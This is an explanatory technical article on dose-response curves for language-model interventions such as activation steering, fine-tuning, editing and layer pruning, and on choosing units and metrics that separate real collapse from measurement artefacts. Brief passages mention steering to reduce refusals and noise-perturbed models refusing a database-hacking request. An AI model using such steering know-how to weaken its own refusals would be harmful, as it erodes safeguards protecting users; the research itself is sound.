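# Dose-response curves and thresholds in interventions on language models

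## What is being increased, and in what units

A large language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers it uses to turn a text into a probability for every possible next token. Developers often want to change a model after training, for example to make it flatter less, do better at chemistry, or correctly name the winner of a recent election. They can train it a little more, rewrite some weights directly, or leave the weights alone and alter the activations, the numbers the model computes while it runs. Each of these is an intervention, a deliberate change to a model's activations or weights.

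A small intervention may have no visible effect, and a very large one can leave a model repeating the same word indefinitely. Pharmacologists study the same problem in drugs with a dose-response curve, which plots dose on the horizontal axis and effect on the vertical axis. For a language model, the dose is the strength of the intervention, and two responses matter. The target effect is the change in behaviour that the experimenter wants, and capability loss is an unintended drop in the model's abilities. Many comparisons go wrong on the horizontal axis, because the strength an experimenter sets is often a poor measure of how much the model changes.

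### Steering, fine-tuning and factual editing

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, a list of thousands of numbers that starts out as a code for the token. The vector passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most of the models below. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. After the last layer, a matrix of weights converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

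Before a layer uses the stream, it rescales its own copy, a step called layer normalisation. The standard version subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. The layer therefore responds to the stream's direction and hardly at all to its length, so doubling every entry leaves the layer's input practically unchanged. The stream itself keeps its length, which varies greatly between layers and models.

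Steering adds a vector to the stream. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, describe the usual method using code safety as an example. They run the model on a set of safe requests and a set of malicious ones, record the stream at one layer, and average each set. The difference between the two averages is the steering vector v. For a new prompt, they replace the stream h at that layer with h + αv, where α is the steering coefficient. A larger α steers more strongly, a negative α steers in the opposite direction, and α = 0 gives the original model, since steering doesn't change the weights.

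Fine-tuning continues the training on new examples. At each step the software computes the gradient, the direction in weight space along which the error rises fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. The learning rate multiplies the gradient and so sets the size of each step. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples include the desired answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and the software uses a score to determine which to favour.

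Factual editing also changes weights, but usually in one calculated step rather than many small ones. The editor picks a weight matrix W and replaces it with W + ΔW, where ΔW is calculated so that the input for one fact ("the Eiffel Tower is in") produces a new answer ("Rome"), while the outputs for other inputs ideally stay the same.

### What the curves look like

Most reported dose-response curves have one of four shapes. The values below are invented. The first three rows give a target effect in percentage points, and the last gives the percentage of unrelated questions that the model still answers correctly.

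| Strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| S-shaped | 0 | 2 | 10 | 50 | 90 | 98 | 99 |
| Rising, then falling | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 15 | 5 |
| Flat, then collapsing | 70 | 70 | 69 | 69 | 67 | 20 | 4 |

Suppose an intervention has the S-shaped target effect and the collapsing accuracy, and the experimenter wants an effect of at least 40 points and will accept an accuracy loss of up to five. The onset strength, which is the lowest strength at which the target effect reaches the chosen size, is 3 on this grid. The usable range starts at the onset and ends before the loss exceeds what the experimenter allows. Accuracy has dropped by three points at strength 4 and by fifty at strength 5, so the usable range is 3 to 4. The fall from 67 to 20 between strengths 4 and 5 is a collapse, meaning a large loss of general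 ability or of coherent text over a small increase in strength. The onset and the usable range both depend on the experimenter's choices. If the experimenter required an effect of 95 points, the onset would be 5, and there would be no usable range because the accuracy loss at that strength is already over the limit.

The row that rises and then falls shows a pattern common in steering. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) pushed models towards concepts such as Paris and found that the effect peaked at a low to intermediate strength, then declined as the output degraded. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) report the same inverted U in all eleven models they steered towards medical categories. A single measurement of the effect is not enough to place a model on such a curve. In the table, the effect is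 40 at both strength 2, where it is still rising, and strength 4, where it is falling.

### A jump or a steep slope

Seven points are too few to tell whether the sharp change in the last row of the table is a discontinuity or a steep continuous curve. At a discontinuity, the response changes by a fixed amount however small the increase in strength. A steep continuous curve looks like an ordinary slope when measured at finer steps. For example, the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − 3))) is smooth, but with k = 50 it climbs from 1% to 99% while x increases by about 0.18, so anyone sampling only at whole numbers would see a jump.

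*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that an ordinary transformer is real-analytic, an especially strong form of smoothness, in its inputs and weights together. The proof works because each component is real-analytic and chains of such functions are too. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) lists the components: matrix products, additions, the softmax that produces probabilities, the common activation functions GELU and SiLU, and layer normalisation, where a small positive constant keeps the denominator away from zero. Increasing α, or adding a growing multiple of a fixed ΔW, therefore changes every next-token probability without a jump. However, the proof puts no useful limit on how steep the change can be, so it doesn't rule out a change steep enough to be a harmful collapse.

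Real jumps occur in mixture-of-experts models, where a router scores many sub-networks and sends each token only to the few with the highest scores. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) locates the breaks where an active and an inactive expert tie. Exact ties take up no volume in the input space, but near one a tiny push swaps the experts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report a result that may be related. In a mixture-of-experts Qwen model, steering with a plain difference of averages lowered the probability of the right answer at every positive strength they tried, by 0.029, 0.153 and 0.357 at coefficients of 10, 30 and 100. In a smaller model without experts, the same kind of vector did almost no harm up to 30. They suggest that routing is easy to disrupt, but their figures show the probability falling further as strength increases, without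 a visible break.

Text can also change abruptly while the underlying probabilities change gradually, because a program that always prints the most likely token switches words as soon as one token's probability overtakes another's. Some doses, such as training steps or the number of edits, come only in whole units, so the smallest increase an experimenter can test is one more unit.

### Units for steering

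A coefficient of 10 can be a large intervention in one model and a negligible one in another. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) measured the average norm of the residual stream at the layers it steered in models from three open families: about 1,577 in Qwen, 772 in Gemma and 35 in Llama. It scaled its coefficients accordingly, using maximums of 1,000, 400 and 10, respectively. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used coefficients of 8 to 14 in Llama and 200 to 1,200 in Gemma, and attributes the difference mainly to how the two sets of vectors are scaled.

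The usual remedy is to divide by the size of what is already there. Relative strength, written η, is the length of the added vector over the typical length of the stream at that layer:

η = |α| · ‖v‖ / r

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the steering vector and r is the average length of the residual stream. If the steering vector has length 10 and the coefficient is 4, the added vector has length 40. At a layer where r is 50, η is 0.8. At a layer where r is 200, the same coefficient gives an η of 0.2, and reaching 0.8 would take a coefficient of 16. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) uses this measure after rescaling all the steering vectors at a layer to a common length.

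The ratio makes sense because layer normalisation makes the next layer respond mainly to the stream's direction, so the effect of a push depends mainly on how far it turns the stream. If v is at right angles to the stream, an η of 0.2 turns the stream by about 11 degrees and an η of 0.8 by about 39, regardless of the raw lengths.

Comparing models at the same raw coefficient can produce false findings. Wu and colleagues first steered Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters this way, and steerability seemed to grow steadily with model size. But the raw vector's length ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the stream's length, with no clear relation to model size, so each model was getting a different dose. When they used relative strength and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts, they could no longer detect a trend. The apparent growth depended on the combination of raw units, a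 crude measure of success, and a fixed layer and strength. Correcting any one of the three removed it.

The value of r also needs a definition, because it depends on which tokens are averaged. In *Steering grids* the Qwen stream averaged 1,577 over the tokens of the prompt but only about 840 over the tokens the model then wrote. A push of 1,000 is therefore an η of 0.63 by the prompt average and 1.19 by the average over written tokens, which is the one that applies while the model is writing. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids this problem by scaling the push to each token's own stream, so that every token receives the same relative dose. The formula is h + α‖h‖v̂, where v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length one.

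Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead stated the dose as a fraction of the median distance between the model's representations of different classes of input, in their case hospital notes from different categories of disease. At the layers they steered, that distance was 666.6 in a small Gemma model and 18.1 in Qwen3-8B. A dose that worked in the Qwen model was only 0.02 of the median distance in Gemma, where it changed 13 of 1,624 generated answers, against 12 for a random vector. Without the conversion to this unit, the result would have looked like evidence that Gemma cannot be steered. A dose of 0.55 of Gemma's median distance changed 118 answers.

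*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of fear-related directions in a model that reads images and text, argues for the contrast on different grounds. At the layers it steered, the stream had a length of 244 to 391 and the steering vectors 33 to 59. Adding a vector as long as the stream would be a push about seven times as large as any contrast in the data, and the paper predicts that it would produce degenerate output, meaning text that repeats, breaks off or no longer depends on the prompt. That is a good reason not to begin a sweep at η = 1, but a weaker reason to give up η, because an experimenter can begin at 0.14. The ratios from Wu and colleagues give a similar conversion, with one natural contrast roughly an eighth to a quarter of the stream's length. The contrast shows when a push leaves the range the model normally covers, but it depends on which classes the experimenter compares, so two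 laboratories with different data would have different units. Reporting α, ‖v‖, r and the contrast lets a reader convert between the units.

Neither measure captures direction. When Raj replaced his steering vectors with random ones of the same length, the average gain in the target behaviour fell from 0.124, on a scale from 0 to 1, to almost nothing. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compared changes of equal size that either turned the activations or only stretched them. At the smallest size, turning raised the model's prediction error 43 times as much as stretching. At large sizes the ratio fell below two, and on a test of grammar stretching did more harm than turning. Equal doses can therefore do very different amounts of damage, and which kind of change does more depends on what the experimenter measures.

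The effect of steering also depends on the layer where it is applied. Raj held η at 0.20, steered at seven depths, and measured how far steering towards one behaviour shifted the others. The average shift was about 0.036 a little before the middle of the network and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports a more severe effect in a model with two billion parameters. In that study, the force of a given coefficient scales with the stream's length, which was about 75 at one layer and 188 two layers later. The same coefficients applied about 2.5 times as much force at the later layer, and the text became incoherent. The paper attributes this to the larger force. But if the force grew in proportion to the stream's length, the relative strength hardly changed, and the later layer was more sensitive to it.

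Even so, the rise in prediction error on Wikipedia text followed η with a rank correlation of 0.82 across 56 settings in Raj's four models. η makes doses comparable in size, but the experimenter still has to measure the response at each layer and for each vector. η also applies only to methods that add a vector. Some other methods rotate the activations or blend them with a modified copy, and an angle or a blending weight has no direct equivalent in η.

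### Units for changes to weights

Fine-tuning offers more candidates for the horizontal axis, and they are less consistent with one another. The learning rate is the most commonly reported. It is useful for comparing runs that share the same data, optimiser and number of steps, but means little otherwise. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained the same four-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and with evolution strategies. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question, used a learning rate of 0.00001. Evolution strategies, which tries out randomly altered copies of the model and moves the weights towards the alterations that scored well, used 0.00075. The first rate multiplies a gradient and the second multiplies an average of random noise, so the two can't be meaningfully compared.

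The number of steps has a different weakness, because the target effect can stop growing while the damage continues. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on an arithmetic puzzle with evolution strategies. The model was near its best score after about 200 steps. Further training added almost nothing, but accuracy on a test of common sense, an ability the model already had, kept falling to roughly 10% below its best. With GRPO, accuracy on that test held steady.

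Distance in weight space looks more objective. It is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the weights. For an edit, dividing this distance by the length of the original matrix gives a rough counterpart to η. After training on four tasks in a row, the models of Hoy and colleagues had moved 173 units under evolution strategies and 1.84 under GRPO, a 94-fold difference, but their scores on the new tasks were similar. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the evolution strategies model lost 3.7 points and the GRPO model gained 0.8. On a test of following instructions, the evolution strategies model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3. Most of the movement under evolution strategies seems to have been drift. Hoy and colleagues show that the method performs a random walk along the many directions in weight space that hardly affect the task, and their formula for the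 length of the walk fits the measurements almost exactly.

They also compared the methods at equal distance, moving the weights by set amounts along each method's direction. General abilities fell faster per unit along the GRPO direction than along the evolution-strategies direction or a random one. Two runs that move the weights equally far can therefore do very different amounts of damage, and the concentrated, targeted update does more per unit of distance. A larger distance also doesn't necessarily mean harm. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions in eight cases, and the models whose weights had changed most tended to gain most on MMLU. Eight cases are few, but the trend is the opposite of what we would expect if distance measured damage.

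The remaining candidate ignores the weights and looks at what the model predicts. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x))

The sum runs over all possible next tokens x, and experimenters average the result over many positions in a text. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose the original model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and the tuned model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. With the original model as P, the divergence is 0.23 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. With the tuned model as P, it is 0.31 nats. Papers differ on which model they use as P, so their figures are not interchangeable.

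KL is useful because it can put very different training runs on one axis. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting, meaning the loss of old abilities during training on a new task. In a small image-recognition network, KL on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for three measures of weight change. In language models, KL accounted for 71%. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned a Mistral model in 48 ways, varying the learning rate, the data, the number of passes, and whether training changed all the weights or only a small add-on. Most runs ended between 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token from their starting point. Beyond about 0.3, the helpfulness score collapsed regardless of the settings.

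Other results show a less consistent relationship between KL and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and losses on other tasks. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), higher KL went with more forgetting on one dataset and often with less on another, though each correlation was based on six runs. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that neither distance nor KL is an established general predictor of forgetting. On this evidence, KL is the best available unit, but it does not predict forgetting reliably in every setting.

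One problem with KL is that it depends on the text used to measure it. In experiments by Hoy and colleagues, the model trained with evolution strategies had shifted less on the first task after training on it than the GRPO model had, by 0.21 nats against 0.38. But subsequent training on mathematics shifted its predictions about chemistry by 0.62 nats, against 0.01 for GRPO. Experimenters worried about capability loss should therefore include text unrelated to the intervention. Raj did this for steering, tuning random vectors until they disturbed unrelated prompts as much as the real ones did. This also shows that KL can be used to compare a change to activations with a change to weights.

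KL also differs from a learning rate or a coefficient in that experimenters measure it rather than set it directly. It reflects what the intervention did to the model, and a model that has started to produce nonsense will usually have a high KL as a result. An experimenter who knows that helpfulness fails near a KL of 0.3 can use that value to decide when to stop a run, but not to predict which learning rate will reach it.

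## Choosing measurements that can tell sudden collapse from gradual decline

In a dose-response curve, measuring the response takes as much care as measuring the dose. Most tests of language models mark each answer right or wrong, which can make a steady decline inside the model show up as a sudden fall in its score.

### How marking answers can create a cliff

Long answers are one cause. Suppose a test asks for a 100-token answer, such as a short program, and counts it as right only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it succeeds with probability p¹⁰⁰. At p = 0.99, the model averages one wrong token per answer and succeeds 37% of the time. At p = 0.97, it succeeds 5% of the time. At p = 0.95, it averages five wrong tokens and succeeds 0.6% of the time.

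In the invented example below, each step in strength roughly triples the chance of a wrong token.

| Strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a token is wrong | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| 100-token answers wholly right | 99% | 97% | 90% | 74% | 37% | 5% |
| 5-token answers wholly right | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% | 86% |

The same damage to the same model would look like a collapse between strengths 3 and 5 in a test that used only long answers, but like a mild decline in one that used only short answers.

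Accuracy can also collapse suddenly when the test items have similar margins. An item's margin is the score the model gives the right answer minus the score it gives the highest-scoring wrong answer, and the model gets the item right as long as the margin is above zero. Suppose an intervention lowers every margin by 1 per unit of strength. If all the margins start between 2.9 and 3.1, accuracy is perfect at strength 2.8 and zero at 3.2. If they are instead spread evenly from 0 to 6, the same intervention lowers accuracy by about 17 percentage points per unit of strength until it reaches zero at strength 6.

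*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general rule as A = P(Z > τ), where Z is a continuous score, τ is the pass mark and A is the ability that the benchmark reports. For margins, accuracy at a given intervention strength is the share of items whose starting margin was larger than the amount lost at that strength. Accuracy falls steeply where many items have similar starting margins. On a real multiple-choice test, it levels off near chance, which is 25% with four options.

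An ordinary transformer's probabilities change continuously as a steering vector or a weight change grows, so the experimenter needs to know whether they drop steeply over the range where the score does or decline steadily across it.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

This argument began with reports that some abilities, such as adding four-digit numbers, were absent in small models and appeared abruptly in large ones. Researchers called these abilities emergent. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came mainly from the metrics. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for over 92% of the claimed cases. One required an exact match with a target string, and the other gave credit only if the right option had the highest probability.

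Schaeffer and colleagues then rescored the GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers by the number of wrong tokens, and the curves became smooth. When they generated more test questions, they found that small models that had seemed to score zero were above chance. They also made "emergent" abilities appear in image-processing networks by using harsh enough metrics.

Later work accepts the arithmetic but disputes how much it explains. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plotted exam results against training loss. Performance rose sharply once loss fell below a certain level, not only in accuracy but also in two continuous measures: the probability of the right option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the predicted probabilities. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several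 continuous measures, including KL divergence and word length, changed abruptly at the same time.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to screen BIG-Bench for jumps. The formula divides the total change in score by the size of a typical step. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get a value of 8.5, which is below the cutoff for emergence, even though the score rises by 70 percentage points in the last step.

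These studies compare models of different sizes or at different stages of training, but the logic applies to interventions too. A sudden fall in a right-or-wrong score is weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model. To check whether one occurred, the experimenter has to measure something continuous on the same model.

### Generated answers and likelihoods under noise

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of several models. On benchmarks that score generated answers, performance stayed nearly flat up to a certain amount of noise and then collapsed. But one of these models, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, declined smoothly on a likelihood-based benchmark, which uses the probabilities the model assigns to text. Peng and colleagues had earlier reported gradual degradation, and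 Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to this difference in metric.

The model's coding score declined gradually at first, then collapsed over several measurements. The model solved 88% of the problems without noise, 80% at a noise scale of 0.003 and 74% at 0.004. The next four measurements, at intervals of 0.0005, were 54%, 45%, 11% and 0%.

Chen and colleagues argue that thresholds don't fully explain the flat region. If the region existed only because the noise was too weak to change which token ranked first, the model would write the same text throughout. They asked the Qwen model for help hacking a government database and compared its answer with those of nine noisy copies, with the most likely token chosen at every step. The copies' wording differed, but all of them refused. The researchers conclude that the flat region preserves the meaning of the answer, not just the ranking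 of tokens.

The experiment excludes the simplest version of the threshold account, but it used one prompt, and every answer was a refusal. Refusing or complying is a yes-or-no outcome, so a model's tendency to refuse could weaken steadily before any answer changed. The noise scale was 0.01, above the level at which coding performance had reached zero. If the two scales are comparable, the example provides little evidence about the region where all abilities are intact. Chen and colleagues also observe that the flat region tends to be wider on easier tests. Margins would explain this too, since they are probably larger on easy questions.

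### Removing layers

Deleting whole layers from a model is a similar case, where the strength of the intervention is the share of layers deleted. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) deleted the blocks of layers that changed the residual stream least. Accuracy on the MMLU exam stayed almost level until about 20% of the layers were gone in Qwen models, 35% in a Mistral model and 45% to 55% in Llama 2 models, and then dropped to the rate of random guessing. The loss on ordinary web text rose slowly and linearly, even where MMLU accuracy collapsed.

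That contrast holds only for models that Gromov and colleagues had "healed" with a little fine-tuning after the deletion. Without healing, the loss, which is a continuous measure, also rose sharply at about the same point as the exam score fell, so all-or-nothing marking can't be the only cause of the collapse in these models. Whether the decline looks sudden also depends on the test. In a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, scores on school mathematics and on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, began to fall with the first deletions.

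In *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the margin directly by removing layers one at a time and tracking the average gap between the right option's score and its strongest rival's. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-4B, the gap at the final layer shrank steadily, and accuracy collapsed once the gap became negative and stayed there. This closely matches the worked example with margins.

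Shi and colleagues nevertheless describe the collapse as structural. In the intact Llama model, the right option takes the lead only at layer 18 of 32, and a model that has lost too many of the earlier layers never reaches that stage. This is compatible with a threshold, since losing layers shrinks the margin, but accuracy holds up until the margin is gone because of how answers are marked. Their results also show that the number of layers removed is an uneven measure of an intervention's strength. Removing only layer 17 left the Llama model with 47% on HellaSwag, while removing only layer 19 left it with 72%. A curve can therefore steepen because the next layer removed is an important one.

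Removing only part of a layer can do less damage than removing all of it. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) removed only the attention parts, which move information between tokens. Removing eight of them lowered accuracy by less than 0.06 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in most cases. Removing twelve lowered it by less than 0.13 in Mistral and Llama models and by up to 0.23 in Qwen models. However, the models only had to choose between labels, and tests of that kind can miss a good deal of damage.

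Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, scored MMLU in different ways after removing layers at different depths. When they compared the likelihoods of the options, only the earliest layers seemed to matter. When the model had to write out its answer, the score also dropped sharply after they removed middle or deep layers.

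Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, set half of the weights in Qwen3-8B to zero and asked it the same questions in two formats. For 39% of the Swahili questions that the original model had answered correctly in both formats, the damaged model failed when it had to write the answer but picked the right option from a list. In English the figure was 12%. In these cases, the first token of the right answer had typically dropped from first place to third or fourth among about 150,000 candidates, which was enough to change the written answer. When asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model wrote "Around 1427" and the damaged one wrote "the 15th century", which was graded as wrong although it is only vaguer, not false.

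Accuracy on a set of written answers fell from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions for which the right answer appeared in at least one of ten random samples barely changed, from 57.0% to 56.3%. On average, the damaged model could still produce the right answer to nearly as many questions as before, but it ranked the right answer first less often.

Likelihood is used in two kinds of measurement here. The first checks whether the correct option has the highest likelihood. It is still an all-or-nothing test with its own threshold, though it is often easier to pass than a test that requires a written answer. The second is continuous, such as the probability of the right answer or the loss on a text, and only this kind can show a gradual decline when all-or-nothing scores collapse suddenly.

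### A real collapse with a smooth cause

Suppose a company uses a steered model to write 100-token programs that have to be exactly right. At strength 5 in the table above, 95% of the programs fail, even though 97% of the tokens are still correct. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes a similar point about the dispute over emergence, arguing that whether a jump is an illusion depends partly on what the metric means for mastery of the task. If users need the whole answer to be correct, the collapse in whole-answer accuracy is real, regardless of the shape of the per-token curve.

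The continuous measure is the one to monitor because it can change earlier. In the same table, the chance of a wrong token triples between strengths 0 and 1, while the success rate falls by only two points, which would be hard to detect with a 100-question test. An experimenter who watches only the success rate may see nothing unusual until the next increase in strength is already too large.

However, a continuous measurement can miss a collapse. In the healed models of Gromov and colleagues, the loss on web text rose steadily through the point where MMLU scores collapsed, so the collapse could not be predicted from the loss. Shi and colleagues found that the internal vectors of models that had lost half their layers were still highly similar to those of the intact models, although accuracy had already collapsed.

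A more useful measure comes from the benchmark's own questions, and for multiple choice it is the margin. The average margin can hide very low margins on some questions when the questions differ widely, so it helps to record the lowest tenth as well. For long written answers, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) uses the largest loss on any single token of the correct answer. This suits an exact-match test because one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. It also helps to record the loss on general text, which can reveal damage outside the benchmark.

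### Grids, seeds, judges and discarded outputs

Even with good measures, an experimenter can draw the wrong curve, most easily by testing strengths that are too far apart. If Chen and colleagues had tested coding only at noise scales of 0, 0.003 and 0.006, they would have seen scores of 88%, 80% and 0%, and could not have told whether the drop from 80% to 0% was gradual or sudden. The interval with the largest drop therefore needs more points. A single odd point can also mislead. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, a small Qwen model lost 0.13 in accuracy on film reviews with eight attention parts missing, but less than 0.04 with sixteen missing.

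Small tests have a similar effect. If a model's true success rate is 0.6%, it will score zero on a 100-question test more than half the time. The model then appears to have lost an ability it still has in weak form.

An experiment with only one random seed can mislead, because the experimenter sees only the outcome that seed happened to produce. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights or the order of the training examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, small models trained to add numbers fell into two groups depending on the seed. The grouping remained under the continuous measure, so thresholds alone can't account for it, which makes the result a reply to Schaeffer and colleagues as well.

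Averaging over seeds creates the opposite error. Suppose five fine-tuning runs each collapse from 70% to zero, at strengths 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Their average falls steadily by 14 points per step, even though every run collapsed suddenly. It is better to plot each run as well as the average. In steering, averaging over sampled texts, or over vectors built from different examples, can cause the same error.

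Automated judges can give misleading scores at high intervention strengths. Many experimenters measure the target effect by asking a second language model to score each answer, and that model will usually return a number even when the answer is incoherent. If the intervention is meant to make a model refuse less, the judge may score a page of repeated words as compliance, and the effect will seem to keep growing after the model has broken down. The same page may score low for politeness, which would make an intervention meant to increase politeness seem to fade. Experimenters can check for this beforehand by adding deliberately broken text, such as repeated phrases and shuffled sentences, to the answers the judge scores.

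In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) partly address the problem by recording coherence at every steering strength. They steered a Qwen model between conflicting values, such as honesty and helpfulness, and had each answer's fluency, relevance and consistency scored from 0 to 100. Steering moved the judged trade-offs in both directions, and coherence fell at the stronger settings. The trend remained when they kept only answers with a coherence of at least 85, but they note that this comparison conditions on output quality. Each point on their curve is also based on only 35 to 40 valid judgments, and the curve has no error bars.

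Discarding broken answers before averaging can do more than hide the damage. It can reverse the curve. Take 100 prompts at two strengths, with invented counts:

| | Strength 4 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent answers | 90 | 20 |
| Coherent answers that show the effect | 54 | 16 |
| Effect among coherent answers | 60% | 80% |
| Effect among all answers | 54% | 16% |

After filtering, the stronger setting looks better, though it ruins four out of five answers. The 20 remaining answers may also be unusual, perhaps because their prompts were short or because steering hardly affected them. The filtered figure is still useful for describing how the model behaves when its answers are still coherent. It should appear next to the unfiltered figure, with the number of answers behind each.

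### What to record at each strength

A useful minimum is four measurements at every strength, including zero, with the same prompts and questions each time.

| Measurement | How to take it |
|---|---|
| Target effect | Average over all answers, and separately over the coherent ones |
| Generated-answer benchmark | Let the model write its answers, and count broken ones as wrong |
| Likelihood measure | Loss on the correct answers to the same benchmark, plus loss on unrelated text |
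| Share of degenerate output | Percentage of all answers, by a rule fixed in advance |

The generated-answer benchmark should include some long answers. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) found that compressed models could fail badly at writing even on simple prompts. One prompt was for the steps in making a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

The four measurements are most informative together. If the benchmark score collapses while the loss on its correct answers rises steadily over the same strengths, a threshold is producing the sudden drop, and the loss can show how close the model is to it. If both worsen abruptly at the same strength, as they did in the unhealed models of Gromov and colleagues, the change inside the model is steep as well, and smaller steps in strength are safer. If written answers fail while the model can still pick the right option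 from a list, it probably still has the answers but ranks them lower. If the target effect drops just as degenerate output rises, the model has probably stopped producing usable text, and the drop doesn't show that the intervention has stopped affecting the behaviour.

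## Why stronger steering first works and then fails: the mathematics

As the steering coefficient α grows, a model usually shows more of the target behaviour at first, but its text eventually becomes incoherent. Taimeskhanov and colleagues explained much of this pattern with a single formula for next-token probabilities. They derived the formula in a model far simpler than a transformer, then checked its consequences on eleven real models.

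### A model simple enough to solve

In the simplified model, the vocabulary splits into separate groups of tokens, called concepts. For example, lower-case letters could be one concept, capitals another and Greek letters a third. The context (the text so far) contains tokens from only one concept, but the next token can come from any. A token's probability depends only on whether the context comes from the same concept, and is higher when it does. For instance, "e" is more likely after "languag" than after "LANGUAG".

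The model stores a vector h for each context instead of computing it through layers, and training can set that vector freely. A matrix W turns h into one score per token. The softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities.

The last assumption is that the model is perfectly trained, meaning its probabilities exactly match the frequencies in its training data. Taimeskhanov and colleagues defend this by arguing that real models memorise much of their data and that such a simple dataset is easy to fit. When they trained the model on one, its loss was 1.3318, and the lowest possible value was 1.3317.

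As usual, the steering vector v is the average activation over positive contexts, which belong to the target concept, minus the average over the same number of negative contexts, which don't.

### Steering multiplies each probability

Because W is linear, adding αv to h adds αWv to the scores. Wv is the average score in the positive contexts minus the average score in the negative ones. In a perfectly trained model, a token's score is the logarithm of its probability, plus a constant that is the same for every token and cancels in the softmax. Steering therefore raises the score of token z by αM(z), apart from another such constant, where

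M(z) = average of log p(z | positive context) − average of log p(z | negative context)

Taimeskhanov and colleagues call M the token's log-odds. It is above zero for every token in the target concept and at or below zero for every other token. Raising e to the power of the new scores gives the steered probabilities:

p_α(z) = p(z) · e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) · e^(αM(z′))

Each unit of α multiplies a token's probability by e^M, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one again. Only the differences in M between tokens matter, because adding the same number to every M leaves the probabilities unchanged.

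If the prompt and all the negative contexts come from the same concept, adding v once (α = 1) moves the prompt's scores from the negative average to the positive average, so the model predicts exactly what it would after a positive context. Above α = 1, the model extrapolates to predictions that no context in the training data would produce.

In an invented example, a model with three tokens is steered towards joy. "Ecstatic" and "happy" belong to the target concept and have M values of 3 and 2, while "table" has an M of 0. The prompt is about furniture, so "table" has a probability of 0.90 before steering.

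| α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ecstatic" (M = 3) | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| "happy" (M = 2) | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| "table" (M = 0) | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Average M | 0.21 | 1.09 | 2.23 | 2.67 | 2.86 |
| Both joyful tokens | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Rise in loss (nats) | 0 | 0.36 | 1.87 | 4.14 | 6.71 |

### Why most tokens peak

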